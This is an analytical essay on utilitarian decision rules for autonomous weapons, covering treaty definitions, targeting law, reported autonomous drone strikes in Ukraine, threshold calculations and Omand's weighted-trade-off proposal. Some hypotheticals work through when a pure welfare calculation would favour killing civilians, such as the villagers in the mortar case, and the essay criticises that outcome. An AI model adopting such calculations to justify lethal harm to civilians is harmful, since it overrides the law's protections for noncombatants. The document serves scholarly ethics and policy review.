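# Welfare-Maximising Decision Rules for Autonomous Weapons and How They Can Be Verified

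## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and the idea of maximising welfare

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A proposed welfare-maximising rule would have such a weapon choose the available action with the best expected total of good and harm for everyone affected, including enemy soldiers and bystanders. There is no evidence so far that anyone has fielded a weapon that uses this rule. The proposal still needs to be assessed because drones that find their own targets have apparently begun to kill people in Ukraine, and because the law of war already sets out how a human attacker must choose.

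### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Some autonomous weapons are old and fairly simple. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry, classifies weapons by the human's place in the "loop" from finding a target to firing at it. With a pistol, the human is in the loop, because the pistol fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. With a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot, the human is on the loop, because the rifle fires only at a target that a person has selected. With a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside an area once somebody has switched it on, the human is out of the loop. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome in the same class. A commander can still switch the sentry gun off, so the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree, but these weapons act so fast that the power to intervene counts for little.

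States took longer to agree on a definition. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a text about systems that can "identify and/or select" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On 4 September 2026 it adopted a new characterisation by consensus, which the lawyer Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group now characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

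The agreed wording leaves unclear which equipment counts as part of a weapon. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which could fire without the data. Drafts that used the phrase "functionally integrated" excluded the station from the weapon, but the new phrase, "operating together", is looser. The group's chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same thing and only avoids terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different parts may spot the target, check it and fire from one attack to the next. With the word "capable" added, equipment that could contribute to such an attack may count as part of a weapon even if it does not contribute. It may then fall under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting.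 Article 36 requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it is unclear whether states meant the review to extend that far. This matters for a decision rule because the rule may run on one machine, such as a drone, while using probabilities from several others, and a review of the drone alone would miss those other machines.

The words about loss of life are also open to argument. An earlier wording by the chair, which Sari (2026) quotes in a separate paper on target selection, required only that the system engage a target. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also count non-lethal force. Campaigners complain that the agreed text does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being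 finalised*. Governments also disagree about the law itself. Russia contends that existing law already governs these weapons, while most of the governments in the talks hold that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law governs targeting and binds every party to an armed conflict, whichever side is in the right. Three of its duties matter most when someone chooses a target.

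*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a gun crew sees two lorries on a road, one taking shells to the front and the other taking bread to a village. The crew may fire at the first lorry but not the second, even if hunger in the village would end the fighting sooner. The duty also protects soldiers who are out of the fight, so the driver of the ammunition lorry stops being a lawful target once he surrenders. Each attack must have a "specific military objective", but states have not agreed on what this means for autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that some states read the phrase as allowing a class of targets, while others argue that for an autonomous weapon it must mean one particular target.

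The rule of *proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. It applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. Suppose a mortar team has set up in a courtyard beside a house where a family is sheltering. If the mortar is shelling a bridge while a battalion crosses it, a commander may judge that the advantage of a strike justifies the risk to the family. If the team has run out of ammunition and is packing up, a strike that carries the same risk is much harder to defend. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so the commander has to judge what is "excessive" from what he or she could expect before the attack.

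*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. A squadron with orders to destroy an arms depot might watch the gate for a day, learn that the cleaners leave at six, come back at night with a smaller bomb, and turn away if a bus pulls up outside. Attacking at noon would break the law if waiting until night was feasible, even though the depot is a lawful target at noon too and the deaths of a few cleaners might not be excessive. For a drone out of radio contact, the hardest precaution is calling off the attack when the bus arrives, because no human is there to notice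 it.

These duties fall on people. Bruun and colleagues drew on a 2022 workshop of 27 legal experts, who all held that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions about force but cannot replace them. States seem to agree that a commander may rely on autonomous functions for part of the work, but they disagree about how much. One reason the experts gave for a limit is that some duties demand judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Anyone who proposes a welfare-maximising rule, which takes the form of a calculation, has to deny this or show that a calculation can replace the judgement within some narrow range of cases.

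### Maximising welfare

Maximising welfare means doing whatever brings the most good or least harm, counted over everyone affected. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. A decision-maker lists the available actions (fire, wait, fire at something else, withdraw), considers how each might affect everyone involved, weights each result by its likelihood, and takes the action with the best total. One attraction is that a single principle covers every case, whereas the law has separate rules for prisoners, hospitals and bridges, which sometimes give no clear answer. Another is that a machine would apply the principle without fear, anger or fatigue. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The entry also cites research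 in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

However, any machine has the advantage of being free of fear and anger, even a drone that attacks every truck it detects. If Johnson's argument works, it is a reason to take a tired gunner out of the decision, but not a reason to prefer a welfare-maximising rule to a simpler one. The case for the welfare-maximising rule has to rest on the quality of its choices.

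Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage and leaves out the lives of enemy soldiers. It can look like a welfare calculation that lawyers have already accepted, but a welfare-maximising rule would include those lives and value military advantage only to the extent that winning benefits people. Such a rule also has no separate test for distinction. It weighs harm to civilians in the same way as harm to anyone else, and in the case of the two lorries it could favour destroying the bread.

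### What fielded weapons do now

People still control most of what looks like robot warfare in Ukraine. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial and two ground drones with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya. Human operators controlled all five machines. Software that marks notable objects for an operator does not make a weapon autonomous either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives such software as an example of AI in an assisting role. Three other cases are better candidates for autonomous weapons.

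Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in a one-off test in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the interview. By his account, the drones had no link to a human and sent back no video, and piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treated the story as a manufacturer's claim, and Small Wars Journal prefaced its own assessment with "if true". Both were right to be careful, because the account rests on one witness, who builds such systems and wants Ukraine's rules changed, and nobody watched what the drones identified before they struck. The drones' autonomy is still plausible, and an idle boast is less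 likely because Kokhanovskyy was describing something those rules prohibit.

The evidence is better for Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone struck a gas station in July 2026 and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. The *New York Times* reported the case on 24 August, as did Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Ukrainian investigators and outside experts who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to machine vision, and the drone could operate without any parts for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. It failed to clear a building and exploded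 near people sheltering.

The investigators belong to one side of the war, but wreckage can show that a drone had no radio link, so it is fairly well established that this one flew the last stage autonomously. It is less clear how much the drone chose. People sent it to the area and set the type of target, and the software reportedly picked the particular object. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software selected the three people who died.

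Ukraine may have used its Hornet drones as autonomous weapons, but the evidence is thin. Cory Alpert wrote in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (The Straits Times, June 2026) that the drones "reportedly" struck many targets that month in Mariupol, on the route between Russia and Crimea, without human intervention. Alpert writes that the drones' makers programmed them to lock on to targets, but a drone can also lock on to a truck that an operator has picked out on a screen, in which case a human has made the decision.

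International bodies have been more cautious still. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons when they held a press conference in Geneva some weeks before the November 2026 review of the CCW. This seems inconsistent with an earlier finding by a UN panel of experts, which Alpert cites, that a Turkish drone attacked retreating fighters without a human decision.

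According to the available descriptions of their software, these weapons match sensor data to target types. Bruun and colleagues treat this as a general feature of autonomous weapons, which use preprogrammed target profiles and attack when something in the environment triggers them, so the people who launch them may not know the exact target, place or time. Iron Dome similarly uses radar data on an object's direction and speed to distinguish threats from other objects. To compute welfare, a weapon would also need estimates of who is near the propane tanks, what would happen to them, how losing the fuel would affect the course of the war, and how much each of those things matters. No evidence found so far shows that a fielded weapon does this. Armies keep targeting software secret, so the lack of evidence is not proof, but Kokhanovskyy's description of the Bakhmut drones, "Everything it sees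 will be killed," suggests that they do not weigh welfare.

JURIST reports that the CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states settled on "elaborate" instead and left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

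### What a reviewer has to answer

For now, a reviewer works with existing law and proposed bans and limits that states have not agreed on. The questions below are in the order a reviewer needs the answers.

1. What exactly does the rule compute? Until its proposer has written down which actions it compares, whom it counts and how it adds up the results, there is nothing to check.
2. May the result override the law of war? The reviewer has to know whether distinction is a constraint, meaning a prohibition that holds however much good breaking it would do, or one more consideration in the total.
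3. What are the weights, the numbers that say how much one kind of good or harm counts against another, and who has the authority to set them?
4. How reliably can the weapon tell what it is aiming at when the enemy puts out decoys, objects or signals that look like military targets and draw wasted attacks?
5. How good are its estimates of collateral harm, the civilian death, injury and damage that an attacker expects but does not aim at? They are hardest to make for dual-use objects, such as a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital.
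6. How often did the rule fail in trials and simulations, and how closely did those resemble the war in which somebody means to use it?
7. What has anyone proved about the rule mathematically, and does the proof concern the weapon or only a model of it?
8. What will the weapon do in a situation that neither its specification nor its tests covered? The operators who sent a drone after propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia may never have asked what would happen if it hit a building first. Somebody has to decide where, when, for how long and against which types of target the weapon may operate, and who watches it while it does.

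## Writing the rule as a calculation

Anyone who proposes a welfare-maximising rule should be able to write it down. The general form is short:

> expected welfare of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome if the weapon takes that action) × (value of that outcome)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes". The value of an outcome is itself a weighted sum of each kind of good or harm in it (such as a death, an injury or a ruined house), with harms counted as negative. The weapon takes the action on its list with the highest total.

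The formula compares actions only by their average value. If every death counts equally, one certain death is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths, so a proposer who is more worried about rare disasters has to assign them a worse value. The formula also doesn't specify which actions to compare, what weights to use or whose deaths to count. A small numerical example shows how much depends on these choices.

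### A vehicle that may be a missile launcher

A weapon detects a vehicle that has probability p of being a missile launcher. Decoys make p hard to estimate, but suppose the weapon estimates it correctly. If the weapon leaves a real launcher alone, the launcher kills 12 people. A strike kills three bystanders whether or not the vehicle is a launcher, and also kills a crew of two if it is one. Every death counts equally and nothing else counts, so the best action is the one with the fewest expected deaths.

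- Leaving the vehicle alone costs 12p deaths.
- Striking it costs 3 + 2p deaths.

Striking is better when 3 + 2p is less than 12p, which is when p exceeds 0.30. At p = 0.5, the expected deaths are 4 from striking and 6 from not striking. At p = 0.2, they are 3.4 and 2.4.

The strike threshold is low, at 0.30, because a mistaken strike kills three people, while sparing a real launcher leads to seven more deaths than hitting it (12 instead of five). At p = 0.35 the weapon would therefore fire even though the vehicle is probably harmless and the strike would probably kill three people without saving anyone.

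The figure of 12 is also less certain than it looks. In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Zając (2023) splits a proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive. Software already helps estimate the damage, which is mostly a matter of physics. The military advantage is much harder to quantify. Commanders can often say roughly how many people an attack will kill, but rarely how many it will save. A tank crew or a platoon sergeant usually knows only that destroying enemy tanks helps.

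Zając avoids this problem by putting a "price tag" on each type of military hardware, so that commanders decide beforehand how much collateral damage its destruction can justify. If destroying a launcher could justify killing up to three bystanders, a weapon could strike one without predicting whom the launcher was about to kill. That seems more workable than the full formula in a long war of attrition, but the weapon would be applying the commanders' earlier judgement about launchers in general rather than maximising welfare in the particular case. It would also still need a separate rule for how sure it must be that the vehicle is a launcher.

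### Choices that come before the sum

Even with the casualty figures settled, the threshold moves a long way when the proposer changes what goes into the calculation.

| Version of the calculation | Cost of striking now | Cost of the best alternative | Strike when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths equal; strike or leave | 3 + 2p | 12p | 0.30 |
| Enemy crew left out | 3 | 12p | 0.25 |
| Two later deaths from a power cut included | 5 + 2p | 12p | 0.50 |
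| Waiting added to the list | 3 + 2p | 7.1p | 0.59 |
| Bystanders count three times; no waiting | 9 + 2p | 12p | 0.90 |
| Bystanders count three times; waiting added | 9 + 2p | 11.3p | 0.97 |

**Whose welfare counts.** *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) lists the people whose lives a weapon may have to trade off: combatants and civilians on both sides, and combatants who have surrendered. A welfare-maximising rule counts them all. Leaving out the enemy crew, as the law of proportionality does, lowers the threshold only a little here because the crew is small, but it could determine whether the rule permits an attack on a barracks full of conscripts.

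The calculation can include everyone and still give some people more weight than others. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a nation may prefer its own civilians to enemy civilians but must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. On that view, if the 12 people are the attacker's own soldiers, they count about the same as the bystanders. If they are the attacker's own civilians, they may count for more, which would lower the threshold below 0.30.

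The threshold also depends on the period over which deaths are counted. Suppose a strike on a bridge also damages the power station next to it, and some people die days later because their phones have run out of battery and they cannot call an ambulance. Zając thinks these deaths clearly belong in the calculation, although some lawyers read the law more narrowly. If a strike on the launcher brought down a power line and two people died as a result, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. But counting over a longer period can also favour striking. If the launcher would otherwise survive and kill another 12 people tomorrow, the threshold falls from 0.30 to about 0.14. A proposer who counts only the first hour leaves out real deaths, but estimates for the whole war would be mostly guesswork.

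Subtracting the same baseline from every action does not change which action comes out best, but it does change what a proposer can say about the weapon. At p = 0.5, the expected number of deaths is four for striking, 3.55 for waiting and six for leaving the vehicle alone. A manufacturer could truthfully report that striking saves two lives on average compared with leaving the vehicle alone, even though waiting would save more. The baseline also affects the choice itself if the rule treats deaths the weapon causes as worse than deaths it fails to prevent, because somebody then has to define what would have happened without the weapon.

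Suppose the list of actions includes waiting, in which the weapon keeps watching until it has identified the vehicle with certainty. If the vehicle is a launcher, there is a 30% chance that it fires during the wait and kills 12 people, after which the weapon does not strike. In the other 70% of cases, the weapon strikes the launcher and five people die. If the vehicle is not a launcher, nobody dies. The expected number of deaths from waiting is therefore p × (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5), or 7.1p, where p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher.

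Striking at once is now the best option only when p exceeds about 0.59. Leaving the vehicle alone is never the best option, since 7.1p is always less than 12p. So at p = 0.5, a weapon that follows the principle will wait if its designer gave it that option and fire if not.

The law helps determine which options to list. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, counts precautions among the conditions for a lawful attack, so a list that includes neither further checks nor a smaller warhead may already be a legal problem. The list must also include holding fire because, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) stress in *Programmed to Obey*, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

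Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would attack every lawful target they found, treating legal permission to attack as an order. In a shorter piece, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they recall the "naked soldiers" of Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, whom enemies could lawfully have shot but chose to spare. A welfare-maximising weapon would partly meet this objection, because its calculation would count a soldier's life and so spare him if his death achieved nothing. It would not meet the part about dignity, which rests on the possibility that a human being has a change of heart, for any reason or none. They allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh this loss.

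If each bystander killed by the strike counts three times, striking costs 9 + 2p against 12p for leaving, and the threshold is 0.90. Each extra unit of weight raises the threshold by 0.30, so above a weight of three and a third, the strike is not justified even when p = 1. Whether a weight of three is defensible is a moral and political question that can't be settled with the formula.

British forces have used a much stricter setting. Armed Reaper drones in Afghanistan could release a weapon only with "zero expectation of civilian casualties", according to the University of Birmingham's *Make the case for drones* (2014). Applied to the launcher, that rule forbids the strike at any value of p, because three bystanders die in every case. A very high weight would also forbid this strike, but any weight, however high, would permit it if the launcher threatened enough lives, such as those of a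 whole city. The British rule as stated would forbid it however many lives were at stake.

Someone who knows only that a weapon follows the principle of maximising welfare therefore cannot tell whether it will fire at a vehicle that is 50%, or even 80%, likely to be a launcher. That depends as much on the list of options and the weights as on the principle.

### Omand's proposal

The clearest recent version of such a rule comes from Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who set it out at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, adapts his remarks. The British government was already debating the subject. Its 2022 policy promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets, but some officials now want that involvement to be optional, according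 to a *Financial Times* story quoted in the blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026).

Omand starts from speed. A British or French warship facing a drone swarm in the Strait of Hormuz might have only seconds to respond, so he thinks that people will increasingly have to set the limits in advance and supervise, because they will not have time to approve each shot. He then lists what a person who approves a strike has to ask today:

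- Is this a legitimate military target?
- How good is the intelligence behind the identification?
- What military effect would an attack have?
- How many civilians would it be likely to kill?
- Is that harm proportionate to the military advantage?
- Could some other means achieve the same thing at a lower cost to civilians?
- Is there time to wait?

Most of these questions correspond to parts of the formula. Confidence in the identification is p, and the military effect and civilian deaths are the outcomes. The questions about other means and about waiting fill in the list of actions, so a weapon that applied them would have to consider the option that moved the launcher threshold to 0.59. The proportionality question requires the weights. Omand calls the questions "weighted trade-offs between competing values" and thinks a trained AI system ought to be able to optimise across them, using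 weights that commanders assign and can adjust to the circumstances, much as they adjust rules of engagement now.

Omand takes his weights from the law of war, so his proposal is not a pure welfare rule. "We do not need to invent new ethics," he says. He weighs military effect against civilian harm, as proportionality requires. Harm to the launcher's two crew members would presumably not count against a strike, and weakening the enemy would count in its favour even if it left nobody better off. Omand also includes the question of whether the target is legitimate among the trade-offs, though it looks more like a condition that an attack must meet. He does not say whether a large enough benefit could justify attacking an illegitimate target.

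In 2014 Omand chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones, which believed that nobody would be able to develop autonomous weapons that could tell combatants from civilians as the law requires. It urged Britain to lead efforts towards an effective ban. In the university's *Drones are here to stay*, published that year, Omand and the commission's academic lead, Nicholas Wheeler, wrote of the legal and moral values at stake: "This is not something that can be programmed." Omand now says that generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code have changed his mind. He also thinks that some settings, such as the sea, are easier than a crowded city.

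Better AI could resolve the doubt about recognising civilians, but the commission had other objections. CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014), a summary by a Washington think tank, mentions the danger that such weapons would act in unintended ways in unanticipated situations, and the difficulty of holding anyone to account for a war crime when no human controlled the weapon.

Omand bases accountability on the record an AI system can keep. Its weights can be "explicit, logged and auditable", whereas a soldier who decides in three seconds under fire leaves little for an investigator to examine. If the system makes a wrong decision, he holds the commander who set the weights responsible. Having explicit, logged weights is probably the most attractive part of the proposal, because outsiders could argue about a weight of three on bystanders before anyone used the weapon and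 check afterwards which weight was in force.

However, the log would need to contain every option the weapon compared and the estimated outcomes of each, as well as the weights. Suppose that a weapon kills three bystanders beside a harmless lorry, and the log shows only that p was 0.45 and that all deaths counted equally. On those figures, the strike was right if the only alternative was to leave the lorry alone, but wrong if the weapon could have waited. If an engineer left waiting off the list of options, the engineer might be at fault rather than the commander.

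The way the weights enter the machine also affects what the log can show. Omand describes both a logged weight function and moral reasoning that people have encoded through training. The log can show exactly why the weapon fired if separate software multiplies the estimates by the commander's weights. But if a trained network takes the weights as one input among many, the log shows only which weights the commander set, and somebody still has to check whether the network applied them. Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors than people, but he gives no trial results to support this.

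*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) handles the weights differently. It simulates an autonomous weapon in scenarios that differ in two scores, one for force protection, which stands in for the military advantage of attacking, and one for proportionality. The system derives the weights on the two scores itself and ranks the scenarios by expected utility. The paper assumes that the weapon's recognition system supplies reliable scores. Even if it does, no commander would have chosen the weights, so the method would remove the person on whom Omand's account of responsibility depends. An investigator could at most blame whoever approved the method for deriving the weights.

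### Options that do not kill

Omand asks whether other means would do less harm to civilians, but does not ask about harm to enemy soldiers. A welfare-maximising rule gives a reason to look for ways to spare them too, and some people think an autonomous weapon should always have such options and prefer them.

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, which predates his defence of autonomous weapons on distinction, Wood argues that the better these weapons are, the weaker the case for making them lethal. He accepts the advocates' claims that machines will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and have no lives to protect. A machine can therefore move closer to find out whether a figure with a gun is a child with a toy, and if it is destroyed in the process, the loss is mainly financial. Wood argues that a machine this good hardly ever needs to kill, because an army wins by putting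 enemy soldiers out of action, and a bullet through the knee generally does that. Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and death is unnecessary if disabling works just as well.

In the launcher example, the machine's having no life to protect does not in itself help the 12 people whom the launcher may kill while the weapon waits. It may help them indirectly, because an expendable machine can fly closer and identify the vehicle sooner. If that cut the chance of the launcher firing first from 30% to 10%, the expected deaths from waiting would be 5.7p and the strike threshold would rise to about 0.81.

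The best reply to Wood is that disabling may not work as well as killing. A wounded soldier can sometimes still shoot, and nobody can fire a Hellfire missile so that it only wounds. Wood concedes that he has no direct answer if lethal weapons are more effective, because the principle of necessity then allows them. He argues instead that the state bears the burden of proof, and that its Article 36 review of the weapon should have to show both that killing brings a real military advantage and that the machine must be able to kill without a human's permission. Where there is no time to approve each shot, a human could give permission in advance for whatever force the machine selects as appropriate.

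This last concession is a large one, because a commander who grants blanket permission before a battle is in much the same position as Omand's commander, who sets the weights and then lets the machine decide. Wood also doubts that a machine could judge the minimum necessary force, so he wants it to be non-lethal by default. A welfare-maximising weapon would have to make that judgement constantly.

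Still, the welfare-maximising rule favours non-lethal options more strongly than the law of necessity does, because it does not require them to be as effective as lethal ones. Suppose the weapon could try to disable the launcher without killing anyone, with a 60% chance of success. If the attempt fails, the launcher fires and kills 12 people, so the expected number of deaths is 4.8p. A strike kills five people even when the vehicle is certainly a launcher, so trying to disable it is better at every value of p, although a strike would be certain to stop the launcher. If disabling worked only 50% of the time, a strike would be better above p = 0.75. If it worked 40% of the time, waiting would be slightly better than trying to disable the launcher.

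An army might well reject the result at 60%. If the 12 people are its own soldiers and the launcher is real, nearly five of them die on average under the non-lethal option, which spares three bystanders and two members of the enemy crew. Counting all lives equally means that the rule will sometimes sacrifice an army's own soldiers, and people who think a commander owes more to his or her own troops will consider that wrong.

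Coleman (2015), in *Possible Ethical Problems with Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*, uses "non-lethal" for weapons whose intended effects are temporary, minor and reversible, which excludes Wood's shot to the knee. Virtually any of these weapons can still kill in some situations, and police experience suggests that people do not always use them the way the developers tested them. Entering zero deaths for such an option is therefore too optimistic. An army can also use them to make killing easier, for example by driving soldiers out of cover with tear gas and then shooting them. Coleman thinks this is almost certainly why the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare, and the ban keeps them off the weapon's list however well they score.

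Coleman also worries about harm to civilians. Some advocates would use non-lethal weapons on a mixed crowd and sort the fighters from the bystanders afterwards, arguing that a little deliberate harm to everyone is better than the accidental deaths explosives would cause. A device that stunned everyone around the launcher, including bystanders, might score very well in a calculation that counts only deaths. But using it would mean aiming at civilians, which the duty of distinction forbids even when the harm is small.

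## Deciding whether the calculation may override the rules of war

A device that stunned everyone around the launcher could come out best in the calculation and still be illegal. A proposer therefore has to say beforehand whether the law or the calculation prevails. There are four main designs:

- The calculation alone: the weapon takes the action with the best expected welfare, whether or not the law permits it.
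- The law alone: the weapon follows the law of war and its commander's rules of engagement, and nothing else.
- Constraints first: the weapon discards every forbidden action and then picks the one with the best expected welfare from those that remain.
- Learned habits: the weapon responds as training on many examples has taught it to, without a written list of prohibitions or an explicit sum.

An invented case helps to tell them apart. A mortar crew has dug into a hillside, where the weapon cannot hit it, and will kill 20 people in a nearby town unless it gives up. Three villagers carry food up to the crew every evening. If the weapon kills the villagers, the crew has a 50% chance of giving up before it fires. Killing the villagers therefore leads to an average of 13 deaths (3 + 0.5 × 20), compared with 20 if the weapon spares them.

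### The calculation alone

On these figures, a weapon that only maximises welfare kills the villagers. This choice can be defended because the people in the town have as much claim to live as the villagers do, and sparing the villagers leads to seven more deaths on average. The lawyer Gabriella Blum thinks that absolute rules make us overlook people like those in the town, because we can count the victims of an attack but only imagine those it would have saved. Hayashi (2025), in *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, quotes Blum's example of the people who would have died in an invasion of Japan if the United States had not dropped the atomic bombs.

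Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, accepts that this kind of reasoning has force but thinks it is incomplete. Utilitarianism is concerned with what will happen, whereas the opposing view, which Nagel calls absolutism, is concerned with what one is doing. On that view, an attacker must direct hostility at its proper object. The attacker may shoot a man who is throwing grenades, because he is the threat, but may not machine-gun his wife and children to distract him, even if that would make it possible to capture him alive. The three villagers are in the same position as that family. Nagel treats people who supply soldiers with food as protected, since they serve needs that soldiers share with everyone else.

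Nagel also offers a tentative test: whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim, not just to the world at large. The attacker can tell an enemy soldier "It's either you or me," but can tell the villagers only that their deaths would be useful. A utilitarian may answer that a reasonable villager would accept the calculation. Nagel anticipates this reply and admits that the test needs more work, so it probably won't persuade anyone who doesn't already feel the difference.

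Giving deliberate killing a very large weight would spare the villagers, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it, as with the bystanders near the launcher. Nagel's prohibition instead requires an attacker to avoid murder, not to minimise the number of murders.

Even Nagel, who defends absolutism, thinks it may become impossible to keep to a prohibition when the reasons for breaking it are overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain, though breaking it would still not be justified. This seems very hard to program, because a person who breaks the prohibition can accept having done something terrible, while an exception in software only sets a threshold above which killing civilians is allowed.

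An impartial calculation also depends on which side's victory would be better for people overall. Destroying a launcher may save 12 people today, but it also helps one army, and victory or defeat may affect both countries far more than anything that happens near the launcher. If the weapon belongs to an invader whose quick defeat would be better overall, the calculation could require it to refuse a lawful attack, and could even favour its owner's surrender. Hayashi quotes the utilitarian philosopher William Shaw, who warns that sober calculation "may well dictate capitulation" even when the stakes are extremely high.

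If two opposing armies bought the same weapon and gave it the same facts, both weapons would calculate that the same side ought to lose. No army would want such a weapon, so a proposer would presumably restrict the calculation to people near the target and the next few hours, or let the owner enter a value for its own victory. The first option leaves out most of the consequences. With the second, both sides would enter a high value, and the rule would no longer be impartial. There is also no agreed neutral measure. Hayashi finds two measures in the work of the lawyer Jeremy Rabkin, one that favours a democracy's victory over a tyrant and one that counts casualties. These conflict if the tyrant could win quickly.

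Finally, the 50% in the mortar case is a guess about other people's will to fight, and commanders have got such guesses badly wrong. Hayashi's main example is the Franco-Prussian War. The Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called a war's speedy conclusion its "greatest kindness". His forces burned villages and killed male residents in reprisal for ambushes, and captured Napoleon III at Sedan in September 1870, but the French formed a new government and irregular fighters appeared across the country. Paris fell because of a failed French offensive, a botched uprising and an approaching food shortage, not because of the Prussian bombardment in January 1871. In the mortar case, if killing the villagers carried a one-in-five chance of reprisals that killed another 50 people, the expected death toll from killing them would rise from 13 to 23, and the calculation would favour sparing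 them.

### Firm rules on utilitarian grounds

Many utilitarians would not want the weapon to make this calculation at all. *Act utilitarianism* judges each action by its own consequences, while *rule utilitarianism* uses consequences to choose rules and then tells people to follow them. Brandt defended rule utilitarianism for war in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972). He argued that only welfare can justify the rules, but that once they are in place they bind absolutely, and "immediate expediency is not a moral justification for infringing the rules." Hare (1972) likewise separates two levels of moral thinking in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*. He argues that people should learn general principles that form good character, and that more specific principles can help with particular cases.

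According to Hayashi, Shaw thinks states should train soldiers never to consider attacking civilians. His reason is that soldiers are far more likely to attack when they shouldn't than to miss one of the very rare cases in which an attack would do more good than harm. Hayashi objects that if attacking civilians really would maximise welfare, an act utilitarian still has to say that the well-trained soldier who refuses is acting wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly.

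This seems right as a criticism of Shaw's theory, but it matters less to a weapon's designer, who makes one choice for every case the weapon will meet without knowing which are the rare ones. If a ban does better across all the cases, the designer has a good utilitarian reason to build it in.

It is less clear whether a ban still does better when a machine does the calculating. Much of the case for training soldiers this way rests on human weakness. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists reasons why machines might eventually judge better than soldiers. They have no fear or anger, they can hold fire when unsure because they need not protect themselves, and they can combine information from more sources in less time. They might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what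 they already expect. Arkin says this may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

These advantages would weaken Shaw's argument if it relied only on the risk of mistakes about the case at hand. In the mortar case, killing the villagers saves lives on average whenever the chance that the crew surrenders is above 15%, so the machine would not have to be a good predictor. The argument has to rely on harm outside the case, such as retaliation or other armies copying the exception. Nagel mentions the second danger, that an exceptional measure may set a disastrous precedent. At a 50% chance of surrender, killing the villagers saves seven lives on average, so the ban saves more lives if each such attack leads to more than seven deaths elsewhere.

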